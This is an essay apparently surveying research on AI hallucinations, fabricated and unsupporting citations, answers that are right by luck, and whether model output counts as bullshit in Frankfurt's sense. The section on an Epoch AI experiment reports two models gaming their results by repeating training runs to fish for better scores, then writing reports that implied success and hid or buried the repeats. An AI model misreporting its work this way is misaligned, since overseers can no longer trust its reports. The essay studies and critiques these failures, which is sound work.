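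Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that models have no internal monitor of uncertainty and must always produce an answer. The models that Steyvers and colleagues studied had internal probabilities that separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions in SimpleQA. At least some of the problem is that readers do not see these probabilities.

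Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object that it compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a bare model, without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence, and science is reliable largely because written records, replication and hostile reviewers expose such errors. Telescopes and databases help people gain knowledge even though a telescope does not perceive anything and a database has no memories of its own life.

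Cabitza and Colombo compare two doctors who use the same model. The first consults only the model, while the second uses it within a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict and requires the doctor to verify each statement before it enters the patient's record. The second doctor can therefore trace and challenge the model's claims. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called such additions only partial remedies, which might even make answers more persuasive without making anyone responsible for them.

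Cabitza and Colombo are right that a tracking record can give an assistant's answer warrant, even if the model stays the same and has no beliefs. So the architecture of language models does not make Epistemia unavoidable. It can also be reasonable to accept an answer without examining the evidence, as customers do when they trust a reliable clerk without asking to see the record.

The warning about readers still holds. The experiments show that length and confident wording can increase trust without helping people spot errors, and a system that offers checks cannot guarantee that people will use them. If the second doctor signs every statement without reading the guideline, the answers may be better grounded than the first doctor's, but the second doctor would be no more likely to catch a bad answer.

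### Matching the wording to the evidence

DeVilling proposes that the force of a model's assertions should match the evidence behind them, and expresses this as a ratio:

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

The numerator is the expected strength of the wording, judged by its hedges and qualifications. The denominator is the expected strength of the evidence, which might be estimated from how much the answer overlaps with retrieved documents or how closely it resembles reliable text. A value near 1 means the two match, a much higher value means the answer is overconfident, and a much lower value means it is underconfident.

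The principle is sensible, but the ratio would be hard to calculate. It requires a common scale for wording and evidence, and if a model has no evidence and says so, the ratio is zero divided by zero. Resemblance to reliable text is also a poor substitute for evidence, because the *Varghese* decision that ChatGPT invented looked real enough to fool a lawyer. DeVilling acknowledges that measuring evidence is an unsolved problem and offers the ratio as a guide to what training should reward.

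DeVilling also suggests a scale of wording based on the model's confidence. The model would state its answer flatly above 90 per cent, add a qualification between 60 and 80 per cent, and openly express doubt below 60 per cent. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that readers would benefit from this. But confidence is not the same as evidence. A model may be very confident of a popular misconception that its training text repeats, and on this scale it would state it flatly.

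### A misleading research report

Careful wording also does not help if a text leaves out the evidence against its conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for posttraining language models. The models had to match the gains of a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

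Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Yet both models' reports implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they had recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

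Both reports described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye write that the reports "weren't directly untrue". They leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Unlike an assistant that guesses a delivery date with no relevant evidence, these models had evidence that their methods did not work. Readers could not have seen that from the text, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result themselves.

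## Do the citations in AI answers support what they are attached to?

Epoch AI's researchers could check the two models' reports because they had transcripts of the work. Readers of an ordinary chatbot answer usually have only its citations. Many chatbots now search the web and attach links to their claims, so anyone can compare a claim with its source. Most of these links lead to real pages, but the pages often don't contain what the answer attributes to them.

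### Four ways a citation can fail

The cited source may not exist, like the decision that ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca*. Searching a database of court decisions or papers usually shows whether it does. A dead web address is harder to judge because real pages disappear too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They class the address as stale if the archive has a copy and as hallucinated if it doesn't.

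A cited source may exist but be about something else. In an example from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a model reported that a vaccine remained about 91 per cent effective against symptomatic Covid-19. It cited a paper by its number in PubMed, an index of medical research, but that number belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The percentage was roughly right, and the model had named the correct trial in its text. Reading the title is often enough to catch such a mistake, and language models are good at catching it. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested fourteen models on legal texts in which researchers had replaced the cited decision with another, and the models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the replacements.

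A source can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer had revised a brief with an AI tool. The other side complained that the brief contained made-up quotations from court decisions. The lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the decisions. To find such errors, somebody has to compare each claim with the source's text and judge whether they match closely enough. In tests described in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a version of GPT-5 that could search legal databases found every nonexistent citation, but only 84 per cent of the citations that misrepresented a decision.

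Finally, a source can support a claim without having played any part in producing it. Suppose an assistant writes "Your package arrives on Tuesday" because a weekday usually completes such a sentence. It then looks for something to cite, finds the carrier's record, which happens to give Tuesday, and links to it. The link works and the record bears the claim out, but the assistant would have written "Tuesday" whatever the record said. Jonas Wallat and colleagues put the distinction into the title of a 2024 paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to answer from.)

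Readers can't see this failure on the page, because the answer would look the same if the assistant had read the record first. If the system's logs show no search, the assistant cannot have consulted the record for that answer. But if the record was in the input, the logs don't show whether it affected the answer. To find out, someone has to change the date in the record to Thursday and see whether the answer changes too, running the system several times because its output varies. Deleting the record is a weaker test, because a model that used it the first time might reach the same answer without it.

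A customer who opens the link still gets good evidence about this package. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the assistant follows its sources and so will be right about the next one. Courts have seen a similar problem with lawyers. Garner, writing about legal language, reports a ruling that a lawyer who replaces an invented citation with a real one, without disclosing the invention, has not cured the original false statement.

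### Dead links and invented ones

Rao and colleagues collected about 221,000 web addresses from the answers of systems that can search the web. Their figures for invented addresses come from the smaller of two collections, which contains ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Between 5 and 18 per cent of each system's links were dead, and between 3 and 13 per cent had no copy in the archive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of invented links, and the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report, had the highest. The other systems were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's deep research, two Gemini 2.5 models with ordinary search, and four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Rao and colleagues say this collection has 53,090 addresses, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269.

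The larger collection contains answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8 per cent of the links in these answers were dead.

Whether a dead link ever worked is a clue to how the system produced it. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research had once worked, so the system had probably found them in an outdated search index. None of the dead links from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models made up the addresses.

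Rao and colleagues describe their estimates of invented links as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never copied counts as invented, which pushes the estimates up. When they gave three models a tool for checking links, between 0.4 and 1.8 per cent of the addresses in the final answers still looked invented, and the tool could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent. The tool checks only whether a page exists, so it accepts a working link to the wrong page.

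### Real sources that do not bear the claim out

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research services in August 2025. They divided each answer into statements and had a language model, by default GPT-5, compare each statement with every source the answer listed. A statement counted as unsupported if none of those sources backed it, whether or not the answer had cited them for it. Among ordinary search services, the share of relevant statements that were unsupported ranged from 23 per cent for Bing's chatbot to 47 per cent for GPT-4.5. Among deep research modes, it ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity, with Gemini at 54 per cent.

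Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. On the study's averages, a Perplexity deep research report had about seven relevant statements and about six citations, three or four of them accurate. If 97.5 per cent of the relevant statements had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judging model had classed as irrelevant. For three of the seven systems in the deep research table, including GPT-5's deep research mode, the shares of relevant statements and unsupported ones add up to exactly 100 per cent. The definitions don't require this, so the calculations may contain a mistake. The judging model's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62 over 100 checks). The results are more reliable as evidence that unsupported statements were common than as a ranking of the services.

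*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 130 research queries, checking whether each link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. For each of the eleven commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links opened and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.4, 94 per cent of pages were relevant but only 48 per cent supported the claim. Three open models did worse on relevance, and most of their attempts produced no properly cited report.

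The scoring was strict. A claim failed if the judging model was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. A citation meant only for the last sentence could therefore produce several failures.

More searching reduced the share of claims that the citations supported. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of which information came from which page. Longer searches may also produce reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

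Jeong audited 4,863 citations that three open Chinese models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, made to medical papers and clinical trials. The models had tools for searching biomedical databases and were working on questions that research has not settled. Only 0.7 per cent of the citations overall led to no paper or trial, but GLM-5.1 had invented about 15 per cent of its citations, mostly trial registration numbers.

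A judging model then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the claims they accompanied and found that 15.9 per cent gave no support. A different judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6 per cent. The first judge found full support in only 37 per cent of cases and partial support in 47 per cent, so the 15.9 per cent excludes citations that only partly supported their claims. However, the judges mostly read titles and abstracts, and people without medical training who checked a sample flagged fewer failures. Jeong also tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on the questions but did not audit their citations.

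| Study | Systems | Source missing | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rao and colleagues** | Ten systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3–13% of links invented | Not measured |
| **Narayanan Venkit and colleagues** | Public services, August 2025 | Not measured | 21–69% of citations |
| **Onweller and colleagues** | Eleven commercial models, including GPT-5.4 | 0–6% of links failed | 23–61% of claims |
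| **Jeong** | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 | 0.7% of citations | 16% not at all, 47% only in part |

None of these audits could detect sources that played no part in an answer, but one of Jeong's experiments gives indirect evidence. On 657 hard questions, GPT-5.5 passed 67 per cent with its search tools and 61 per cent without them. GLM-5.1 passed 27 per cent with tools and 31 per cent without. If a model does about as well without its sources, much of what it writes probably doesn't depend on them. The experiment cannot show which citations played no part in the answers.

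### Have invented sources become rarer?

Models that wrote references from memory used to invent a large share of them. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder that found fabrication rates of 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent for GPT-4. The newest models almost never invent references, according to a Stanford study that Губайловский describes in a Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Onweller and colleagues also found low fabrication rates, as did Jeong.

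Citations to real sources that don't support the claim were already common in 2023, when Nelson Liu and colleagues audited AI search engines and found that citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences. That figure is within the range that Onweller and colleagues found for models released two or three years later, although the two studies used different questions and criteria. Such citations now make up a larger share of errors mainly because invented sources have become rarer.

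That decline is uneven. Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing in which models had fabricated about 54 per cent of the references, and GLM-5.1 still made up trial numbers despite having tools to look them up. Jeong also hypothesizes that a real but unsuitable source may do more harm than an invented one, because a working link makes readers more inclined to trust the claim. That is plausible, but Jeong did not test it on readers.

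### Invented references in courts and journals

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. It listed 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models.

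The decline may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 1,622 cases in those eleven months, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. Some of the additions were probably older cases that Charlotin found late, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise in the same way. The total also includes real decisions that were misquoted or misdescribed, but Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database leaves out fake citations that no court has discussed.

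Nobody knows what share of all filings contain invented cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. But *A Typology of Typos* (Sobel, Liu and Park, 2026) examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. One reason it gives is that people are bad at citing too. A thousand filings with invented cases could easily go unnoticed among millions that contain ordinary mistakes.

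The evidence of an increase is stronger in science. Maxim Topaz led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026, and discussed it in a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026). The team found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. In one paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references they checked were fabricated. Topaz began the project after a chatbot added an invented reference to one of his commentaries and he missed it despite checking.

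Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited a similar number of papers, including preprints, and estimated at least 146,932 invented citations in 2025. If that estimate covers only the audited papers, the rate is at least 588 per 10,000 papers, ten times the highest rate reported in *The Lancet*. Preprints may contain more errors than published papers, but the two audits probably also used different criteria. Topaz's team tried to exclude typing errors and shortened titles. Both audits found a sharp rise, but the true level remains uncertain.

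An AI tool can invent a reference even when it starts from a real source. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. The commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references in the published article matched nothing in public databases.

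### How an invented source acquires real documents

Suppose a model invents a paper, an author includes it in a reference list without looking for it, and a second author copies the reference from that list. Both citations go back to one invention, but anyone who searches for the title finds two published papers that cite it and may reasonably take this as a sign that it exists. Ten such papers would be hardly better evidence than one, because none of their authors read the source.

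The same invention can also appear in the work of authors who have never read each other. When two people independently cite the same obscure paper, it usually exists, because they are unlikely to have made up the same title. That reasoning fails if both used the same model, which may give similar answers to similar requests. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes apparently invented researchers, with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who keep turning up in the academic record. A preliminary study found 1,655 records crediting academic work to such authors, according to La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026).

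More often, Topaz says, invented references carry the names of real experts, which helps them get past reviewers. The scholar Sarah Richardson learned about one with her name on it only because a journal's editor wrote to her, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). A reader who looked her up would have found a real researcher and might have taken that as confirmation that the paper existed.

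When a court exposes a fabricated case, its decision becomes a real document that mentions that case. According to an entry in Charlotin's database, a Utah law firm cited *Royer v. Nelson*, a case that existed only in ChatGPT's output. A search for the name can now lead to the appeals court's decision about the firm. That decision is evidence that the case is fake, but a hurried reader could mistake it for support, and a search tool that only matches names could return it as support.

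Legal research services have begun to guard against this. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw puts a notice near the top of any decision that mentions an invented case, usually within a day or two of adding the decision. Scientific papers rarely carry such warnings. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4 per cent of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted, and other papers were still citing them.

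## Can lack of warrant be measured separately from falsehood?

A citation audit compares a finished answer with its sources, but it can't show what evidence the model had when it wrote the answer. To separate lack of warrant from falsehood, a researcher has to control the evidence and the truth independently. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, did this with small invented tables.

### One table, two hidden worlds

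In one of the tables, a candidate qualifies only if three fields all contain "YES". Lucas has all three, while Emma has two and her third field is marked "NOT_SUPPLIED". The model, Qwen3-32B, had to name the only candidate who qualified or answer that the evidence did not establish one. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, not false, and the model could look up Emma's value with one tool call. It wrote that a "YES" for Emma would mean that two candidates qualified, but then excluded her because her value was unconfirmed and named Lucas without looking it up.

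Each table has two hidden completions. In one, Emma's value is "NO" and the right answer is "Lucas". In the other, her value is "YES" and the right answer is that no single candidate is established. The model gets the same table either way, so its answer has the same support in both cases but is true in only one.

A program detects unsupported answers by putting each permitted value into the missing field and working out the correct answer each time. If the correct answer changes, a model that names a candidate without looking up the missing value has made an unsupported claim. The program never reads the hidden value. Similarly, in the package example, someone could check on Sunday whether the assistant consulted the carrier, without waiting to see what arrives on Tuesday.

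Bronder ran 64 cases in which a decisive value was missing. Qwen looked it up in 41 of them and declined to name a candidate in two. In the other 21, it named a candidate without support, and 10 of these answers were wrong and 11 were right by accident. Altogether, 54 of the 64 answers were right, but only 43 had support.

Whenever the program detected an unsupported answer, it fetched the missing value and let the model answer again. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones, which now had support. A procedure that reacted only to wrong answers would have required the correct answers in advance, and it would have left the 11 right answers unsupported.

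Bronder ran a larger experiment to test whether the model changed its answers because of the evidence or just because it had a second chance. Qwen made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses, and Bronder replayed each of the 33 with three versions of the tool's reply that differed by a single character. The model withdrew its answer every time the reply counted against it, and kept it every time the reply supported it or contained no value, so the evidence caused the changes.

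Another 32 cases served as controls because their tables already contained everything the model needed. The answers stayed correct in all of them. But in 30 of these cases, Bronder had given the model redundant evidence to see whether it would disrupt a correct answer, so the controls do not show how often the procedure would raise false alarms in ordinary use. A second model, Gemma 4, did not show the failure. It used the tool in all 512 of its responses and never made an unsupported claim.

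The method depends on a program that can list every value the missing field might have. Nobody can make such a list for a question like whether valerian tea helps people sleep. Studies of more natural tasks therefore use looser standards of support.

### Counting right answers that lack support

*SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about recordings of Indonesian, Thai and Malay speech. Claude Opus 4.8 audited 1,629 answers from three models by comparing the stated reasoning with a transcript and other information about the recording. Reasoning counted as grounded if it cited something audible that supported the answer, ungrounded if, for example, it only eliminated options or restated the answer, and contradictory if it pointed to a different answer.

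Ungrounded or contradictory reasoning accompanied 15.1 per cent of the right answers, which Rajgarhia and colleagues call lucky guesses. Another 9.2 per cent of the right answers were only partly grounded. Lucky guesses were most common when models had to identify dialects, where they made up 19 of GPT-Audio 1.5's 21 right answers.

This measure depends on what models write about their reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached the answer. A model could recognise a dialect but explain its answer badly, or guess and then make up a good reason. Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't show whether the audio caused the answer. They also relied on one AI auditor and checked only a small sample of its labels themselves.

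In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) used timing instead of explanations. They took 93 pictures already separated into a background layer and a layer for each object, and marked which layers supported the answer to each of 300 questions. In some conditions, the models received the layers one at a time. If a model gave the right answer before the supporting layer arrived, it could not have got the answer from that layer.

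Eleven open models received the whole question while the picture arrived in pieces. On average, 39 per cent of their right answers came too early. Across all seven conditions that delivered layers in stages, the figure was nearly 30 per cent. Teja and colleagues think the models were answering from what such scenes usually contain.

The instructions probably encouraged early answers, since they told models to either answer or ask one clarifying question at every turn. The models had also seen every layer by the end and could have changed their answers. The figures therefore describe the moment when a model first answered, and its final answer may have had better support.

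In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027) measured which evidence a model inspected. They planted faults in databases and asked models to find the cause of a visible problem. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The evidence runs from the exchange rates through the payments to the revenue table. A model that names the exchange-rate table after inspecting all three has a supported answer. If it has inspected less than half of this path, Kwok and colleagues count the same answer as a lucky guess.

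Seven proprietary models each attempted 64 tasks twice. They found the right cause in 431 of 896 attempts, and 75 of those right answers were unsupported by this standard. All 75 came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. In tasks where the data was wrong but nothing had visibly failed, all 105 right answers were supported.

That pattern suggests that many of these answers were not lucky. In a pilot study, error messages sometimes exposed the faulty column. In those cases, GPT-5 always found the right cause, though it usually inspected too little of the path. Such an error message is evidence, even if it isn't on the path that the researchers accepted. When Kwok and colleagues replaced the specific description of the problem with a generic one, both accuracy and "lucky guessing" fell, as one would expect if the models had been using the description.

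Their training experiments give better evidence that support and accuracy can change separately. They first trained a model to imitate well-supported investigations. Its accuracy rose from 23 to 34 per cent, but the unsupported share of its right answers also rose, from 10 to 39 per cent. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for inspecting the relevant evidence as it worked. Accuracy rose from 29 to 37 per cent, and the unsupported share fell from 16 to 5 per cent. Measuring only accuracy would have made both methods look successful.

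### Do better models have fewer lucky truths?

In SEABED, lucky guesses made up 26.1 per cent of right answers from the least accurate of the three audited models and 8.7 per cent from the most accurate. Teja and colleagues report a similar fall among open models, from 42 per cent for the smallest to 20 per cent for the strongest. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most accurate model they tested, still gave more than a quarter of its right answers too early.

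Simple arithmetic would produce such a fall. Suppose a model works out the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, with probability g of guessing right. The lucky share of its right answers is then:

L = (1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

With ten options, g is 0.1. A model that works out 20 per cent of the answers has a lucky share of 29 per cent, and one that works out 40 per cent has a lucky share of 13 per cent. The better model's share is lower because it guesses less often and works out more answers.

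Kwok and colleagues found no clear fall in the unsupported share of right answers as accuracy rose. Across the seven proprietary models they tested, accuracy ranged from 19.5 to 68.8 per cent, while that share stayed between 14.8 and 23.1 per cent. It was 16.0 per cent for the least accurate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 14.8 per cent for the most accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Gemini figure is based on only 25 right answers. One possible explanation is that blind guesses rarely find the faulty part of a database, and strong models can use clues in error messages as well as weak ones can.

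Stronger models give more right answers, so they can also give more unsupported right answers even if the share of right answers that are unsupported stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 10 unsupported right answers per 100 attempts, compared with 3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Wrong answers that rest on evidence

The remaining box of the package table contains claims that are warranted but false. SEABED comes closest to counting these, because the auditor also labelled the reasoning behind wrong answers and found it grounded in 9.7 per cent of cases. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

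| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning grounded in the recording** | 446 | About 101 |
| **Reasoning partly grounded, ungrounded or contradictory** | 143 | About 939 |

Of the 143 right answers in the lower row, 89 were lucky guesses and 54 had partly grounded reasoning. Wrong but grounded answers were about as common as lucky guesses.

But most of these 101 wrong answers probably differ from the one about the package whose van broke down, where a careful clerk would have made the same mistake. In SEABED, the recording normally contains what a listener needs, and Rajgarhia and colleagues describe these failures as gaps in reasoning, in which the model heard the right content but drew the wrong conclusion. A careful listener would often have done better, so the evidence did not really warrant the answer. Some cases may be more like the package case, for example if an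 actor who was supposed to sound frustrated sounded angry. A cleaner test would give models records that are usually right but occasionally wrong, as a carrier's records are.

### When support does not predict truth

In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) found that supported answers were not much more often right than unsupported ones, contrary to his or her expectation. A large difference would have made withholding unsupported answers an easy way to reduce errors. Chauhan built a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to find research papers, answer questions about them and cite the relevant pages. The same model then checked each answer against the text of the cited pages, with instructions to treat even a true claim as unsupported if the pages did not contain it.

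Of 41 multiple-choice answers, 25 were supported and 16 were not. Of the supported answers, 22 (88 per cent) were right, compared with 15 (94 per cent) of the unsupported ones. Support was a slightly better guide to correctness on 26 questions without answer options, where 8 of 14 supported answers (57 per cent) were right, compared with 5 of 12 unsupported ones (42 per cent).

These samples are far too small to show that unsupported answers are more accurate. One more mistake among the 16 would have made the two multiple-choice rates almost equal. The results still count against a strong link between support and truth in this system.

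Withholding the unsupported answers would have cut multiple-choice accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537. Chauhan blames the scoring, which treats a blank as no better than a wrong answer. That explanation is correct but limited, because a penalty for errors would not have helped much. Withholding would have avoided one error and lost 15 right answers, so if a right answer earns one point, it would have raised the score only with a penalty of more than 15 points per error. In the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 94 per cent.

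The five studies use quite different standards, so their rates cannot be compared directly:

| Study | What counts as lack of support | Unsupported share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Bronder** | A decisive value is still unknown | 20% |
| **Rajgarhia and colleagues** | The stated reasoning has no basis in the recording or contradicts the answer | 15% |
| **Teja and colleagues** | The answer comes before the supporting layer | 39%, or nearly 30% over all seven conditions |
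| **Kwok and colleagues** | The model inspected less than half of the accepted path | 15–23%, depending on the model |
| **Chauhan** | The cited pages do not contain the multiple-choice answer | 41% |

### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, propose a test of whether a model has the knowledge it failed to use. They take a question that the model answered wrongly and ask it again in up to 30 rephrasings that add no hints. They also vary the instructions and how randomly the model picks its words. The error then gets one of three labels:

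1. If any attempt produces the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. The name comes from research on people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah's.
2. If every attempt fails but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one, the label is expressed uncertainty.
3. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. The knowledge is probably missing or out of reach.

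Kim and colleagues applied the test to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions. With ten rephrasings, 62 per cent of the errors were semantic illusions, 36 per cent were confabulations and 2 per cent were expressed uncertainty. They then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. Confabulations fell to 4 per cent and expressed uncertainty rose to 32 per cent, so most of the confabulations had evidently been guesses that the models would not make when given that instruction.

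They used the labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods were much better at correcting semantic illusions than confabulations. Those based on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge did best on confabulations, correcting about 20 per cent. This supports the idea that the two kinds of error have different causes, though results varied widely between methods.

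Seven of the detectors also gave their highest average hallucination score to responses that openly expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore look effective because it flags responses like "I don't know", which are easy to recognize without a detector.

The labels depend on how many rephrasings the researchers try. One right answer is enough to turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, and further rephrasings can never reverse that. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17 per cent of rephrasings and Llama on 13 per cent. Some of those right answers may have been luck. A model that guessed a person's birth month at random 30 times would have about a 93 per cent chance of being right at least once (1 − (11/12)³⁰). Models don't guess independently each time, so the real chance may be much lower. Kim and colleagues checked that the rephrasings did not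 give away the answer, but that does not rule out lucky guesses.

The test is also applied only to wrong answers, so it misses answers that are right by luck. If the model's first answer is right, Kim and colleagues label the question free of hallucination without testing it further. Suppose a model guesses two people's birthdays with equally little to go on and gets one right. Only the wrong guess can be counted as a confabulation. Rephrasing the questions that the model answered correctly would show which of those answers were stable, but Kim and colleagues do not use rephrasing this way in their labeling.

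### Grounds that a model already has

The studies that do count lucky truths judge an answer against evidence the researchers chose. An answer can lack support from that evidence and still have dependable grounds in the model's training. If a user supplies a brochure about French cheese and asks for the capital of France, the answer "Paris" has good grounds even though the brochure doesn't support it.

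Bronder's design avoids this problem because its tables are invented, so no training text could reveal Emma's missing value. The problem is serious in Chauhan's system. If the questions had four options each, random guessing would have got about four of the 16 unsupported answers right, but the system got 15. Chauhan considers it a real possibility that the model had memorized the papers, which date from 2024 and 2025. The model was also given whole papers, while the check covered only the extracted text of the cited pages. An answer could have rested on a page the model did not cite, or on a table that the text extraction had garbled.

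An experimenter can easily mistake an answer for a lucky guess when the model had grounds for it, as an earlier version of Chauhan's system shows. The system gave the model only four pages of each paper. In 45 cases the right page was not among them, but the model still cited a page in 31 of these and was right in seven. All seven correct citations were to figures or tables, and the model had found their page numbers in an index of captions included in the prompt.

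People can also misjudge which evidence a model needs. Teja and colleagues had annotators mark the smallest set of layers from which a person could answer each question. When the open models received only those layers, their average accuracy fell from 60 per cent with the whole picture to 46 per cent. Isolated objects may be harder for models to interpret, but the models may also have been using parts of the picture that the annotators considered irrelevant.

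The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can inspect the right evidence and then ignore it. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows what a model looked at, not what its answer depended on. The share of right answers that lack warrant could therefore be higher than the rates in the table.

Removing the evidence can help expose both mistakes. Rajgarhia and colleagues cite research in which models correctly answered 49.8 per cent of the questions in an English audio test with the sound silenced. The models did not need the recordings for those answers, which may have come from general knowledge, clues in the wording or guessing. To tell these sources apart, researchers would have to ask many similar questions without the evidence and remove clues from the wording. A model that still did far better than chance would probably have other dependable grounds for its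 answers.

Even then, the result would be an average over the questions asked. A model might know the birthdays of nearly all the famous people in a test and guess everyone else's. If most of the questions were about famous people, the model would look dependable on birthdays in general, and its occasional lucky guess about an obscure person would seem as well founded as its other answers.

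## Are these claims bullshit in Frankfurt's sense?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true. A language model resembles such a speaker when it guesses an obscure person's birthday as confidently as it states a famous person's birthday that it has learned. Some philosophers and computer scientists think "bullshit" fits language models better than "hallucination", partly because a claim can be bullshit and still be true.

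### The liar and the bullshitter

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the central passage of which is reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that the liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be telling the truth. The liar hides that he is trying to make people believe something he thinks is false, so he has to pay attention to what is true. The bullshitter hides that "the truth-values of his statements are of no central interest to him".

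Suppose one clerk reads in the record that a package will arrive on Thursday but tells the customer "Tuesday" to avoid a complaint. Another clerk says "Tuesday" without checking the record, to end the call pleasantly. The first clerk is lying and the second is bullshitting. If the package does arrive on Tuesday, the second clerk's answer was true but still bullshit.

Fisher (2024) lists four conditions that philosophers commonly draw from Frankfurt. Bullshitters do not care whether what they say is true, do not care what their audience believes, intend to hide that they are bullshitting, and are not lying. In Fisher's example, a visiting politician says that the people make this town wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true or whether anyone believes it, as long as the remark seems sincere.

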